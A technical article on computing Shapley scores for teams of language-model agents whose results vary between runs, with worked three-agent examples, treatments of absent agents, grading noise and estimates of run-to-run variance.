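# Estimating coalition values for language-model agents whose results vary from run to run

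## Coalition values and Shapley scores when agents are random

The Shapley score, a method from cooperative game theory, divides a team's result among its members. Developers now apply it to teams of language-model agents, in which several language models, each with its own instructions and tools, work on one task and pass messages to each other. For example, a team that writes software might have a planner that breaks the task into steps, a coder that writes the program, and a tester that runs the program and reports errors. Suppose the program fails the task's checks, and the developers have time to improve only one agent. They want to know which one to improve.

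The log of the failed attempt is weak evidence on its own, because language models normally generate text by random sampling. The same three agents might have passed on a second attempt with nothing changed. The Shapley approach instead compares the success rates of every subset of the team, including the whole team and the team without the tester. Each rate is estimated from a limited number of attempts, so its error carries over into the scores.

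### Definitions and the formula

An *agent* is one role in the team, made up of a model, its prompt and its tools. A *run* is one complete attempt at one task, ending in a grade. A *coalition* is a subset of the agents that is active in a run while the experimenter removes or replaces the others. The score measures different things depending on whether the experimenter removes or replaces them. Three agents form eight coalitions, including the full team and the empty one.

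The *coalition value*, v(S), is the expected score of coalition S. With a pass-or-fail grade, it is the probability that S succeeds. *Agents That Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) takes this expectation over tasks drawn from a distribution and over the randomness in the language model and its environment. Its score can be any number that a program can compute from the record of a run, so the same definition covers success, failure or token usage.

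An agent's *marginal contribution* is the change in coalition value when the agent joins: v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) for agent i and coalition S. It depends on who is already there, since a tester adds next to nothing to a team without a coder. The *Shapley score* averages over this dependence. Maleki, Tran-Thanh and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, describe the average in terms of joining. The agents enter one at a time, every order of entry is equally likely, and an agent's score is its expected marginal contribution at the moment it enters. For a set N of n agents this gives

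$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr]$$

The fraction is the share of the n! orderings of the agents in which exactly the members of S come before agent i. For three agents, it equals 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S contains one other agent, and 1/3 when S contains both others.

The Shapley value is the only rule that satisfies all four of the following conditions. Symmetry requires that two agents with the same marginal contribution to every coalition get the same score. Efficiency requires the scores to add up to the value of the full team. Additivity requires that if the values of two games with the same agents are added coalition by coalition, the agents' scores add as well. The null-player condition gives a score of zero to an agent that changes the value of no coalition by joining it; without this condition, an equal split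 of the team's value would also qualify. This version of efficiency assumes that the empty coalition is worth nothing, which is often false for language models. In *llmSHAP*, which scores the parts of a prompt rather than agents, Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) point out that a model still produces an answer to an empty prompt. Their scores therefore add up to v(N) − v(∅), the gain over that baseline.

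### A three-agent example

Suppose the coalitions of the planner (P), coder (C) and tester (T) have these true success rates on the failed task.

| none | P | C | T | PC | PT | CT | PCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.40 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.55 | 0.70 |

The rates are invented so that any estimate can be compared with the right answer, since nobody knows the true rates of a real team. The task stays fixed, so all the randomness comes from the agents and their environment.

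For the planner, the four marginal contributions are 0.10 (joining nobody), 0.20 (joining the coder), 0.05 (joining the tester) and 0.15 (joining both). The formula gives

1/3 × 0.10 + 1/6 × 0.20 + 1/6 × 0.05 + 1/3 × 0.15 = 0.125.

The same scores come out of the six joining orders, which are easier to check by eye:

| Order of joining | P adds | C adds | T adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, C, T | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
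| P, T, C | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| C, P, T | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| C, T, P | 0.15 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
| T, P, C | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.05 |
| T, C, P | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.05 |
| **Average (Shapley score)** | **0.125** | **0.500** | **0.075** |

Every row adds up to 0.70, the success rate of the full team, and so do the averages.

The *leave-one-out score*, which is the full team's value minus its value without one agent, takes less computation. Here it gives 0.15 to the planner, 0.60 to the coder and 0.10 to the tester. The order is the same, but the total is 0.85, more than the team achieves, because agents that depend on each other each receive the full value of their cooperation. Naudot and colleagues give a minimal example in which two players who achieve nothing alone and 1 together each get a leave-one-out score of 1.

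Shapley and leave-one-out scores can also rank the agents on a real team differently. *MACGen* (2026) reports the percentage of programs that are both correct and secure for all eight subsets of a coding team with a planner, a security adviser and a reviewer. The result is 50.42 per cent without any of the three agents and 70.59 per cent with the full team. Applying the Shapley formula to the eight percentages gives the security adviser 9.95 points, the reviewer 6.58 and the planner 3.64, which add up to the gain of 20.17. Leave-one-out scores instead rank the planner (4.20) above the reviewer (2.52).

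All eight of these percentages are whole multiples of 1/119, which is consistent with one attempt at each of 119 tasks. If each task was attempted once, the reviewer's Shapley lead over the planner is equivalent to three and a half tasks. Running the same agents on the same tasks again could well give a different lead.

### The expected game and the realised game

In game theory, a table of coalition values is called a *game*. The table of true success rates is the *expected game*. If a developer runs every coalition r times, the table of observed success rates is a *realised game*, one of many the same team could have produced. With r = 1, every entry is 0 or 1.

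The next table compares the three-agent example with two possible batches, each with one run per coalition. The empty coalition always fails, so seven runs are random and 128 different batches are possible. Batch A is the most likely, with a probability of 10.7 per cent. Batch B has a probability of 4.7 per cent.

| | True rate | Batch A | Batch B |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| C | 0.40 | 0 | 1 |
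| T | 0.05 | 0 | 0 |
| PC | 0.60 | 1 | 0 |
| PT | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| CT | 0.55 | 1 | 1 |
| PCT | 0.70 | 1 | 1 |
| **Score of P** | **0.125** | **0.167** | **−0.167** |
| **Score of C** | **0.500** | **0.667** | **0.833** |
| **Score of T** | **0.075** | **0.167** | **0.333** |

In batch A, the planner and the tester have the same score. In batch B, the tester scores much higher and the planner's score is negative, as if the planner did harm. The agents are the same in both batches. The scores differ because, in batch B, the coder happened to succeed alone and happened to fail with the planner.

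These are not freak results. Subtracting one Shapley formula from the other gives the gap between planner and tester as

½ × [v(P) − v(T) + v(PC) − v(CT)],

so four of the seven runs settle their order. Working through the sixteen outcomes of those four runs puts the planner ahead, as it should be, in 31 per cent of batches. The two tie in 47 per cent, and the tester leads in 22 per cent. Even the coder, with four times the planner's true score, comes out strictly ahead of the planner in only 63 per cent of batches. The total moves too. In three batches out of ten the full team fails its single run, the scores add up to zero, and any agent with a positive score forces a negative one on somebody else.

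The single-run scores are nevertheless right on average. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, write a random game as V(S, U), where U stands for everything random. For any fixed value of U, V is an ordinary game with its own Shapley scores. They note that averaging those scores over U gives exactly the Shapley scores of the expected game. This holds because the Shapley formula is linear: it only multiplies coalition values by fixed weights and adds them up. The planner's average score over many batches therefore approaches 0.125, although no single batch can produce that number, because with three agents and one run per coalition, every score is a multiple of 1/6.

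Chau, Muandet and Sejdinovic (2023) prove the same result for the mean in *Explaining the Uncertain*, but warn that putting the variance of each coalition's result into the Shapley formula does not give the variance of each score. The formula subtracts coalition values from one another, and subtracting two independent noisy numbers adds their variances. The standard errors of the scores therefore need a separate calculation.

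A realised game must give each coalition a single value. A program that follows the formula literally looks up two coalition values for each of four coalitions and each of three agents, making 24 lookups for only eight coalitions. If it starts a fresh run at every lookup, the coalition PC may succeed when the program scores the planner and fail when it scores the tester. Naudot and colleagues show that the scores then need not add up to the full team's observed gain, because the terms that should cancel come from different runs. Storing and reusing each coalition's result restores the sum.

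Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, deliberately does not reuse stored coalition values. Shah's program estimates Shapley scores from a random sample of joining orders and takes its confidence intervals from the variation between those orders. Reusing stored values would hide the noise in each value and make the intervals falsely narrow. The arguments for and against reuse are both sound, and a small team can satisfy both by using one average per coalition in all the scores and keeping the separate outcomes behind that average to estimate the error.

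Developers who want to know which agent to work on need the expected game, since any change they make will affect future runs. Some proposals use a realised game instead. *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (Yang, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) defines a coalition's value for a given input as the score of the one output that the coalition produces. This definition is coherent for the paper's purpose, which is to share out the reward for a particular episode as a training signal. But as evidence of how good the agents are, a value defined this way has the same weakness as batch B.

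### Credit and blame

Since the team failed, a developer may prefer to score failure. Replacing v(S) with 1 − v(S) reverses the sign of every marginal contribution, so the scores become −0.125 for the planner, −0.500 for the coder and −0.075 for the tester. They add up to −0.70, the change in failure rate from 1 with no agents to 0.30 with all three. So no agent in the example makes failure more likely on average, and the scores do not divide the remaining 0.30 among the agents.

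The sign of a score also depends on convention. Lu and colleagues measure the effect of intervening on an agent, so when the intervention is to remove a useful agent, the effect on success is negative. One has to check the order of subtraction before interpreting a negative score as harm.

A high or low score also doesn't show which agent to fix. The coder's score of 0.500 means that the team depends heavily on its current coder. Measuring how much a better planner would add requires a separate experiment that includes the better planner.

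*Scope Delineation Before Localization* (Sun, Li and colleagues) separates failure attribution, which looks for the source of one failure, from credit allocation, which measures every agent's contribution whatever the outcome. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the source of a failure formally. A mistaken action in a failed run is a *decisive error* if replacing it with a correct one, while keeping the earlier steps and adjusting the later ones to fit, would make the run succeed. If there are several decisive errors, the earliest counts as the cause. *DCFA* (2026) uses the same idea.

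Suppose that in the failed run the planner asked for the wrong file format, the coder followed the plan, and the tester didn't notice the mistake. The planner made the decisive error, but its Shapley score could still be positive. That would remain true even if the coder started each of the next ten failures.

Randomness makes the single-run question harder as well, because a later agent may still go wrong after the correction, or might have caught the mistake without it. Zhang and colleagues had three experts label the errors in failed logs, and the best automatic method identified the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases and the right step in 14.2 per cent. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, object to inferring causes from a finished log, since the reader cannot tell a cause from something that merely occurred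 alongside the failure. They want experimenters to restore the system to a point in the middle of the run, change only the history that the agent sees, and let the run continue.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) raises the related objection that keeping or removing agents does not fully define what is being attributed, because an agent's contribution lies in the content it produced in the actual run and in what other agents did with it. This objection seems right when coalition scores are used to explain one log, but it is much weaker when the scores are about future runs.

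Shapley scores can answer the single-run question if the players are the steps of one recorded run. Shah keeps the steps in S as they were, redraws the others from the same model, and defines v(S) as the probability of a bad outcome over repeated continuations. Shah tested this on an artificial case in which the outcome is bad only if two particular steps both go wrong. Those steps received 0.44 and 0.45, and a third, irrelevant step received about zero. The total was 0.909, against a correct value of 0.91. A positive score here means that a step is to blame for the outcome of that one run.

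## Deciding what the coalition value should measure

The three-agent example took its coalition values as given. On a real team, the developers must first decide what happens to an absent agent, which tasks count and how to grade a run. Each decision changes both the scores and their noise. All three enter the definition of coalition value by Lu and colleagues, which in symbols is:

$$v(S)=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D,\;\xi}\bigl[G(\tau_{S,x,\xi})\bigr]$$

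Here D is the distribution of tasks x, ξ is the randomness in the run, τ is the run's record and G is the grade. τ includes how absent agents are treated, because that affects what happens in the run.

Lu and colleagues compared four treatments: removing an agent, running it on another model, changing its prompt, and asking a language model to imagine the run without it. The benchmarks were PlanCraft (crafting problems modelled on Minecraft), WorkBench (office tasks with calendars, email and customer records), BrowseComp-Plus (research questions over a fixed set of documents) and LiveCodeBench (programming problems). On each benchmark, the agents worked in four layouts: independent (no contact with each other), decentralised (sharing findings as equals), centralised (taking instructions from an orchestrator) and hybrid (both an orchestrator and direct contact). The teams had four to six agents,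 all running GPT-5.4 in the main experiments.

The scores for each benchmark come from 100 tasks and three runs of every configuration. The temperature, which controls how randomly a model picks its next word, was 0. Shah points out that hosted models still vary at this setting, because rounding errors depend on how the provider batches requests. When Lu and colleagues repeated real removals on PlanCraft, the rank correlation between repetitions was 0.76 to 0.86, where 1 would mean that the coalitions ranked in the same order every time.

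### Removing the agent

Removal measures how much the team depends on having an agent in the role at all. Some coalitions cannot run because they lack a necessary agent, so the developers need a rule for assigning them a value. *HiveMind* (Xia, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies a stock-trading team with three analysts, three agents that turn the analyses into market outlooks, and a trader. A coalition can trade only if it contains the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent. Of the 128 coalitions, 49 meet this condition, and *HiveMind* assigns the other 79 a value of 0 without running them.

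A coalition's value has no run-to-run noise if a rule fixes it or if the coalition runs but can never succeed. When runs are graded pass or fail, the grade of a single run with success probability p has variance p(1 − p). This variance is 0 when p is 0 or 1 and is highest, at 0.25, when p is 0.5.

*HiveMind* also needs fewer runs because it stores each agent's output and reuses it whenever the same earlier agents are present. One report from the news analyst is therefore used in 28 of the 49 coalitions. This reuse doesn't change the coalition values if an agent always gives the same output for the same input. Otherwise, one unusually bad report lowers the value of many coalitions.

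Removing agents shifts credit toward those the others cannot work without. Suppose that in the three-agent example only the coder can write to the program file, so the planner and tester always fail without it, whether alone or together. With the other rates unchanged, the coder's score rises from 0.500 to 0.558, the planner's falls from 0.125 to 0.083, and the tester's falls from 0.075 to 0.058. The coder also gets credit for making the others' work usable. Lu and colleagues warn that assigning 0 to coalitions that cannot run may mix up an agent's contribution to the task with its role in keeping the system running.

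Their LiveCodeBench team has this structure, since only the coder can edit the solution. Removing the coder lowered success by a Shapley-weighted average of 0.62 in the independent layout and 0.64 in the decentralised one. In every centralised and hybrid team, removing the orchestrator caused the largest loss, between 0.16 and 0.34. *Agent That Matters* reports a similar result for MetaGPT, a system whose agents play the roles in a software company. The product manager was a dominant veto player, meaning that coalitions without it achieve nothing.

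### Replacing the model or changing the prompt

Replacing the model behind a module, instead of removing the module, keeps every role filled. In *Who's the MVP?*, Yang, Huang and colleagues (2025) divide an agent into modules for planning, reasoning, action and reflection. They assign each module to either the model under test or a small fixed model, Llama3-8b-instruct, and run all 16 combinations. In the empty coalition, the small model handles every module, and the scores divide the gain over that baseline among the modules. A related paper by Yang, Huang and colleagues, *Attribution-Based Analysis and Optimization of Modular Agentic Workflows*, treats the upgrades as the players, to decide which components should get a stronger model.

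Replacement can make the measurement noisier. Suppose a weaker model takes over each absent role in the three-agent example, and it plans almost as well as the original but tests badly. The table compares invented success rates for this case with the original rates under removal. Each variance is for a single run.

| Coalition | Rate, removal | Variance | Rate, replacement | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
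| none | 0 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.210 |
| P | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.35 | 0.228 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.240 | 0.45 | 0.248 |
| T | 0.05 | 0.048 | 0.40 | 0.240 |
| PC | 0.60 | 0.240 | 0.50 | 0.250 |
| PT | 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.45 | 0.248 |
| CT | 0.55 | 0.248 | 0.65 | 0.228 |
| PCT | 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.70 | 0.210 |

Under replacement, the planner scores 0.05, the coder 0.20 and the tester 0.15, so the tester now ranks above the planner. The sum of the variances is 60 per cent higher than under removal, while the total to be divided falls from 0.70 to 0.40. The coder's lead over the next agent shrinks from 0.375 to 0.05. *Who's the MVP?* recommends a baseline model with a moderate success rate because it makes improvements easy to see. Such a baseline also moves the coalition values into the range where single runs vary most.

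Lu and colleagues replaced agents' models with GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model. The median absolute change in success was 0.012, compared with 0.026 for removing an agent, and 46 per cent of the replacements improved success. The teams needed an orchestrator, but replacing its model changed success by only −0.04 to +0.03.

The result also depends on the substitute. In a separate PlanCraft test with five substitutes, the smallest, Llama-3.2-3B, took almost no useful actions, so replacing an agent with it amounted to removing the agent. The rankings also changed with the substitute, particularly among low-ranked agents.

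The intervention can also be a changed prompt. In the same study, an automatic optimiser rewrote the agents' prompts using 100 separate examples, and each rewritten prompt then stayed fixed across coalitions. The score measures the gain from that particular rewrite. Rerunning the coalitions cannot show how much the gain would vary if the optimiser produced a different prompt on another run.

The LiveCodeBench coder gained only 0.02 to 0.03 from its new prompt, although removing the coder lowered performance by more than 0.6 in two of the layouts. This difference is a problem for *HiveMind*, which rewrites the prompt of the agent with the lowest removal score. When Lu and colleagues rewrote one agent's prompt, the average success rate was 44.2 per cent if they chose the agent by removal scores and 49.1 per cent if they chose it by Shapley scores for the prompt change. Developers who plan to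 rewrite a prompt should therefore measure the effect of rewriting prompts.

To compare how concentrated the scores are, the study uses *normalised entropy*. It divides each agent's absolute score by the sum of all the absolute scores to get a share pᵢ, and then calculates −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ / log n. The result is 0 if one agent has everything and 1 if all n agents have equal shares. The original three-agent example gives 0.72. These are the values for PlanCraft:

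| | Independent | Decentralised | Centralised | Hybrid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal | 0.724 | 0.713 | 0.580 | 0.599 |
| Replacement | 0.711 | 0.469 | 0.929 | 0.817 |
| Changed prompt | 0.796 | 0.657 | 0.811 | 0.728 |
| Imagined absence | 0.860 | 0.808 | 0.422 | 0.424 |

Removing agents concentrates the scores far more than replacing them does when there is an orchestrator, but less in the decentralised layout. High entropy is weak evidence that agents share influence, because the measure ignores the scores' signs. If every true score were 0, random errors would still look like influence spread over the whole team, and the typical replacement effect is small enough for this to matter.

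### Asking a model to imagine the absence

Removal, replacement and prompt changes all require running the coalitions. *Efficient Leave-one-out Approximation in LLM Multi-agent Debate Based on Introspection* (Cui, Yao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method that needs fewer tokens. It applies to debates in which agents answer a question, read each other's answers and revise their own. After the debate, an extra prompt tells the remaining agents to rethink the question while ignoring one agent's response. With N agents and T rounds, the tokens needed to assess one agent grow in proportion to N instead of TN². However, the remaining agents' latest answers may already contain what they learned from that agent.

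Cui and colleagues compared imagined absence with real debates in which the agent was absent from the start, using three datasets and teams of three to five. When the absent agent was strong, imagined and real absence moved the team's overall accuracy in the same direction in six of nine comparisons, but the size of the change could differ greatly. In three-agent debates about biographies, real absence lowered accuracy from 59.5 to 46.8 per cent, while imagined absence lowered it only to 55.9 per cent.

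Lu and colleagues gave a separate model the transcripts and a list of agents to disregard, and had it predict whether the task would still succeed. They then ran the task without those agents. On PlanCraft, the prediction did not match the result in 30 to 52 per cent of cases, mostly because the model predicted success and the run failed. Some mismatch is unavoidable when outcomes are random, but in the centralised and hybrid layouts the real coalition values averaged only 0.11 to 0.15, so always predicting failure would have been wrong in only 11 to 15 per cent of cases.

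The next table compares the judged and real coalition values on PlanCraft, with the range across the four judge models. R² compares the judge's squared errors with those from guessing the average real value for every coalition. It is 1 for perfect estimates, 0 for estimates as accurate as that guess, and negative for worse ones. GPT-5.4, which also ran the agents, had the lowest R² in every layout.

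| Layout | R², worst to best judge | Rank correlation, worst to best judge |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | −17.90 to 0.38 | 0.18 to 0.47 |
| Decentralised | −10.21 to 0.78 | 0.52 to 0.72 |
| Centralised | −39.48 to −11.93 | 0.67 to 0.80 |
| Hybrid | −7.79 to −0.99 | −0.08 to 0.14 |

In the centralised layout, the judges put the coalitions in roughly the right order but badly overestimated their success rates. The best rank correlation was within the range for repeated real removals, but every R² was below −11. Results on the other benchmarks varied widely. For independent teams on LiveCodeBench, R² was between 0.79 and 0.96, because success depended mostly on whether the coder was present. For independent teams on BrowseComp-Plus, the rank correlations were all below −0.7, so the judges' order was closer to the reverse of the real one.

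If a judge overestimates the value of every nonempty coalition by the same amount, each agent's score rises by an equal share of that amount and the ranking does not change. Errors that depend on which agents are missing do more damage. Suppose a judge in the three-agent example overrates P, T and PT by 0.30 each because it underestimates how much the team needs the coder. The coder's score falls from 0.500 to 0.300, the planner's rises from 0.125 to 0.225 and the tester's rises from 0.075 to 0.175. Collecting more judgements with the same bias would not correct these scores.

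Real judges show this kind of bias, but its direction varies. In the decentralised layout on LiveCodeBench, normalised entropy rose from 0.148 under real removal to 0.816 under imagined removal, so the coder's dominance largely disappeared. In the centralised layout on PlanCraft, the judge's scores were more concentrated than the real ones. Taking the majority of three judgements by GPT-5-mini raised the rank correlation for hybrid PlanCraft teams from −0.08 to 0.65 but lowered R² from −2.16 to −17.12.

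Using a judge still saves a lot of money. Judging every PlanCraft coalition once, across all four layouts, cost about $27, compared with $705 for running them. But *The Trace Is the State* (2026) objects that when a predictive model estimates an alternative's value, the original run provides no reference for checking the error. Developers who use a judge should therefore actually run some of the coalitions, including ones without the agents that seem most important.

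### Grading a run

The grade can come from a fixed rule, such as the hidden tests in LiveCodeBench, or from another language model, as in BrowseComp-Plus. Shah prefers rules because a grading model adds noise. Its errors also change the average grade. If a grader passes a fraction a of failed runs and fails a fraction b of successful ones, the measured coalition value is a + (1 − a − b)v(S). The constant a cancels in every marginal contribution, so every score is multiplied by 1 − a − b. With both error rates at 0.1, the planner's score falls from 0.125 to 0.100. The scores keep their order if the grader has the same error rates for every coalition, but the gaps between them shrink, which makes them harder to distinguish from noise.

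Scores that are not averages need more care. Xia and colleagues use the Sharpe ratio, calculated over windows of five trading days. This is the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the standard deviation of the returns. The average of these ratios generally differs from the ratio over a long period, however many windows are measured. The ratio can also be negative, as it was when the full team scored −2.78 on Nvidia shares in early 2025 without prompt optimisation. A coalition that cannot trade gets 0 by rule, so it ranks above one that trades at a loss, and the trader can get a negative score for making trading possible.

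The choice of score can change which agents look useful. Lu and colleagues audited MDTeamGPT, a medical consultation team, by replacing one agent's model at a time. Replacing the specialist's model raised the score on ethics questions by 0.06 and slightly lowered diagnostic accuracy. Replacing the safety reviewer's model lowered the ethics score by 0.08 and diagnostic accuracy by 0.010. There were 100 diagnostic questions, so a change of 0.010 is one question, and the differences in accuracy are much weaker evidence than those in ethics.

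### An average over tasks or one failed task

Because the Shapley formula is linear, an agent's score over a task distribution is the average of its scores on the individual tasks. Changing the mix of tasks can therefore change the ranking even if the agents stay the same. *More Is Not Always Better* (2026) reports Shapley scores from all 32 subsets of five agent components. Reflection scored 0.004 on HotpotQA, where questions require facts from several documents, and 0.065 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Memory scored −0.016 on HotpotQA and 0.015 on GSM8K, though the negative score was not statistically distinguishable from zero.

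Developers investigating a failure can average over the kind of work the team does, or fix x at the task that failed. The two targets answer different questions:

| | Average over tasks | One failed task |
|---|---|---|
| Source of variation | Tasks and runs | Runs only |
| Value of the full team | Expected success rate on this kind of work | Probability that another attempt at this task succeeds |
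| Question about failure | Which agents does the team's general success rate depend on? | Which agents does success on this task depend on? |

The planner's score of 0.125 belongs in the right-hand column. If most of the team's tasks are too simple to need a plan, the planner's average over tasks could be close to zero, and improving the planner would do little to reduce the overall failure rate.

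Neither target explains why the recorded run failed. Explaining that requires treating the steps of the run as players, as in Shah's method. *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (2026) compares the recorded result with the result when chosen steps follow a baseline behaviour. At the other steps, its simulation keeps the recorded action if the situation is unchanged and draws a new one if it differs. The developers still have to choose the baseline, which could be a random action, so they must again define absence, this time for a step.

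The choice of target also determines how much reruns help. If a coalition with an average success rate of one half always passes half the tasks and always fails the others, rerunning the same tasks adds no information, and only new tasks improve the estimate of the average. Reruns do help if the coalition passes each task half the time. For a single failed task, all the noise comes from the runs, so more runs of each coalition always reduce it unless the success rate is 0 or 1.

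If developers measure the coalition value on a single failed task and the full team almost never succeeds on it, the agents' scores add up to nearly zero, although a smaller coalition that does succeed can still reveal a harmful agent. Counting the failure that led developers to choose the task also biases the estimate. If they include it as one of ten runs of the full team, the expected estimate in the example is 0.63 instead of 0.70. Each agent's score falls by about 0.023, which doesn't change their ranking but makes the team look worse than it is. Using only fresh runs avoids this bias.

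## Measuring how much the team varies from run to run

Fresh runs of the same coalition on the same task differ. A *pilot*, a small batch of runs before the full measurement, gives a first estimate of how much they differ. Its design depends on the sources of variation, because developers can hold some fixed, have to average over others, and should keep a few out of the data.

### Sources of variation

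One source of variation is the random sampling of tokens, the words or parts of words that a model generates one at a time. A different token early in the planner's output can change the plan, and therefore everything the coder and tester do afterwards. Setting the temperature to 0 removes this source of variation, because the model then always takes the most probable token.

*ReasonBENCH* (Potmatitis, Ramani and colleagues, 2025) tested ten reasoning strategies, ranging from asking a model one question to searching through many partial solutions, and repeated every measurement 30 times. For some strategies and benchmarks, it also compared temperatures of 0, 0.35 and 0.7. The middle half of the scores covered about as wide a range at 0 as at 0.7, and in several cases a wider one, so random token choice alone does not explain the variation. The paper lists batching, the provider's infrastructure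 and random steps within the strategies as possible causes, but does not test them.

The rounding errors that Shah blames arise because computers store numbers with a limited number of digits, so the result of a sum depends on the order of the additions. In a common 32-bit format, 100,000,000 + 1 − 100,000,000 gives 0, while 100,000,000 − 100,000,000 + 1 gives 1. The number of requests that a server handles together can change the order of its additions, which alters the token probabilities very slightly. If two tokens are almost equally probable, that can be enough to swap their ranking, and the two runs then continue from different texts.

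Tools and live environments add variation too, since search results change and network requests time out. Even an environment that always starts in the same state can magnify small differences between runs. In *Business Arena*, Pan, Lian and colleagues (2026) had 15 models each run a simulated trading company ten times in the same market, where early decisions changed the money and stock available later. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest average final worth, $188,488, but the standard deviation across its ten runs was $66,641, and one run ended below the starting capital of $80,000.

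In a team, the timing of messages matters too. The coder can use the tester's report to fix an error only if it arrives before the coder submits the program, so a delay of a few seconds can change the result. *AgentLens* (Podivilov, Lomshakov and colleagues, 2026) describes a related fault in a coding assistant that made several tool calls at once. A run crashed because of a race condition, in which the result depends on which operation finishes first. Only one agent was involved, but several agents working in parallel have more opportunities for this kind of fault.

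A provider can also update a model, or the software that serves it, without changing the model's name. Unlike the other sources of variation, an update shifts all later runs together, so averaging more of them does not remove its effect. The way a provider serves a model can matter as much as the model's version. When Podivilov and colleagues hosted GLM-5.1 themselves, its average quality index over five evaluations was 67.3 out of 100, with a standard deviation of 0.9. The index was 60.6 when they used the model through OpenRouter, which forwards requests to outside providers.

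Finally, the grader may be a language model. Podivilov and colleagues had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 judge the same pairs of runs, one from each model. The judges picked different winners in 23 per cent of 157 comparisons. In 18 per cent of the comparisons each judge preferred its own model family, and in 5 per cent each preferred the other's. This is a risk when a model from another family replaces the absent agents, because the grader's bias then depends on which agents are in the coalition.

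A judge inside the team can also add noise. On Game of 24, a puzzle about combining four numbers to make 24, Potmatitis and colleagues replaced the model that assessed partial solutions with an exact check. Average scores rose and variation between runs fell. The tester in the three-agent example has a similar role, so an unreliable tester could make the team's results less predictable.

### The variance of a success rate

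Suppose a coalition has a true success rate p on one task, and the developers run it r times independently. The variance of the observed success rate is

$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat p)=\frac{p(1-p)}{r}$$

and its square root is the standard error. The planner and coder together have a true rate of 0.60. With ten runs the variance is 0.024 and the standard error is 0.155, so four or eight successes out of ten would be unremarkable. The tester alone, with a rate of 0.05, has a standard error of only 0.069.

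The formula requires independent runs. If every pair of runs has a correlation of c, the variance of an average over r runs is 1 + (r − 1)c times as large as it would be with independent runs. A correlation of 0.1 nearly doubles the variance of a ten-run average. Runs become correlated when they share a cause, such as a stored output from an earlier agent or an hour of slow responses from the provider.

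With several tasks, each task x has its own success rate pₓ. The variance of a single result, from one run on a randomly chosen task, has two parts:

$$\underbrace{\operatorname{Var}(p_x)}_{\sigma_B^2,\ \text{between tasks}}+\underbrace{\mathbb{E}\bigl[p_x(1-p_x)\bigr]}_{\sigma_W^2,\ \text{within tasks}}$$

The between-task variance, σ²_B, reflects how much the tasks differ in difficulty for this coalition, and the within-task variance, σ²_W, is the run-to-run noise. If the developers draw m tasks at random and run each r times, the variance of the average is σ²_B/m + σ²_W/(mr), so reruns reduce only the second term.

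The *intraclass correlation* is the share of the variance that lies between tasks:

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma_B^2}{\sigma_B^2+\sigma_W^2}$$

The intraclass correlation is the correlation between two runs of the same task. It is 1 if each task gives the same result on every run but results differ between tasks, and 0 if all tasks have the same success rate, strictly between 0 and 1.

*AgentLens* contains enough data for a worked example. It has 16 programming scenarios, each with two versions of a simulated user, one relaxed and one irritable, for a total of 32 test points. Podivilov and colleagues ran the coding assistant with GLM-5.1 five times on every point and used fixed checks, such as software tests, to determine whether it passed. They chose a mid-range model to expose the variance.

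| Passes out of five | Test points | Observed rate p̂ | p̂(1 − p̂) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| 1 | 3 | 0.2 | 0.16 |
| 2 | 5 | 0.4 | 0.24 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.6 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 4 | 0.8 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 15 | 1.0 | 0.00 |

The average of the last column over all 32 points is 0.1025. This underestimates the variance within tasks, because each p̂ comes from the same five runs as the variation around it. Multiplying by r/(r − 1) = 5/4 corrects the estimate to 0.128.

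The observed rates have a variance of 0.100 across tasks. Noise remaining after averaging five runs accounts for 0.128/5 = 0.026 of that, which leaves a variance of 0.074 between tasks. The intraclass correlation is therefore 0.074/(0.074 + 0.128) = 0.37, so almost two thirds of the variance in a single result came from differences between runs of the same task.

Two runs per task are enough for a rough estimate of the noise. The variance within tasks is half the probability that two runs of the same task disagree, so developers can estimate it by halving the share of tasks on which the two results differ. In the *AgentLens* data, two runs of the same point would disagree 26 per cent of the time. Over five runs, 16 of the 32 points gave mixed results. The share of tasks with mixed results grows with the number of runs, so it is comparable only between studies that used the same number.

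### Recent measurements

In *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, Sediqin, Dalmia and colleagues (2026) ran five agents, each with a different model, on 50 tasks from Agents' Last Exam, a benchmark of long professional assignments that scripts grade as a pass, a partial pass or a failure. Each agent attempted every task five times. The share of tasks on which an agent's grade varied between runs ranged from 18 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 46 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

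Sonnet also attempted each of 87 tasks five times. It passed 19.3 per cent of the individual runs, but passed all five runs on only 13.8 per cent of the tasks. Of the 24 tasks that it passed at least once, it passed 12 every time. If every task had the same success rate of 19.3 per cent, Sonnet would pass all five runs on only about 0.03 per cent of tasks, so success rates differed greatly between tasks. The variance of the scores was 0.143 between tasks and 0.040 within them, which gives an intraclass correlation of 0.78.

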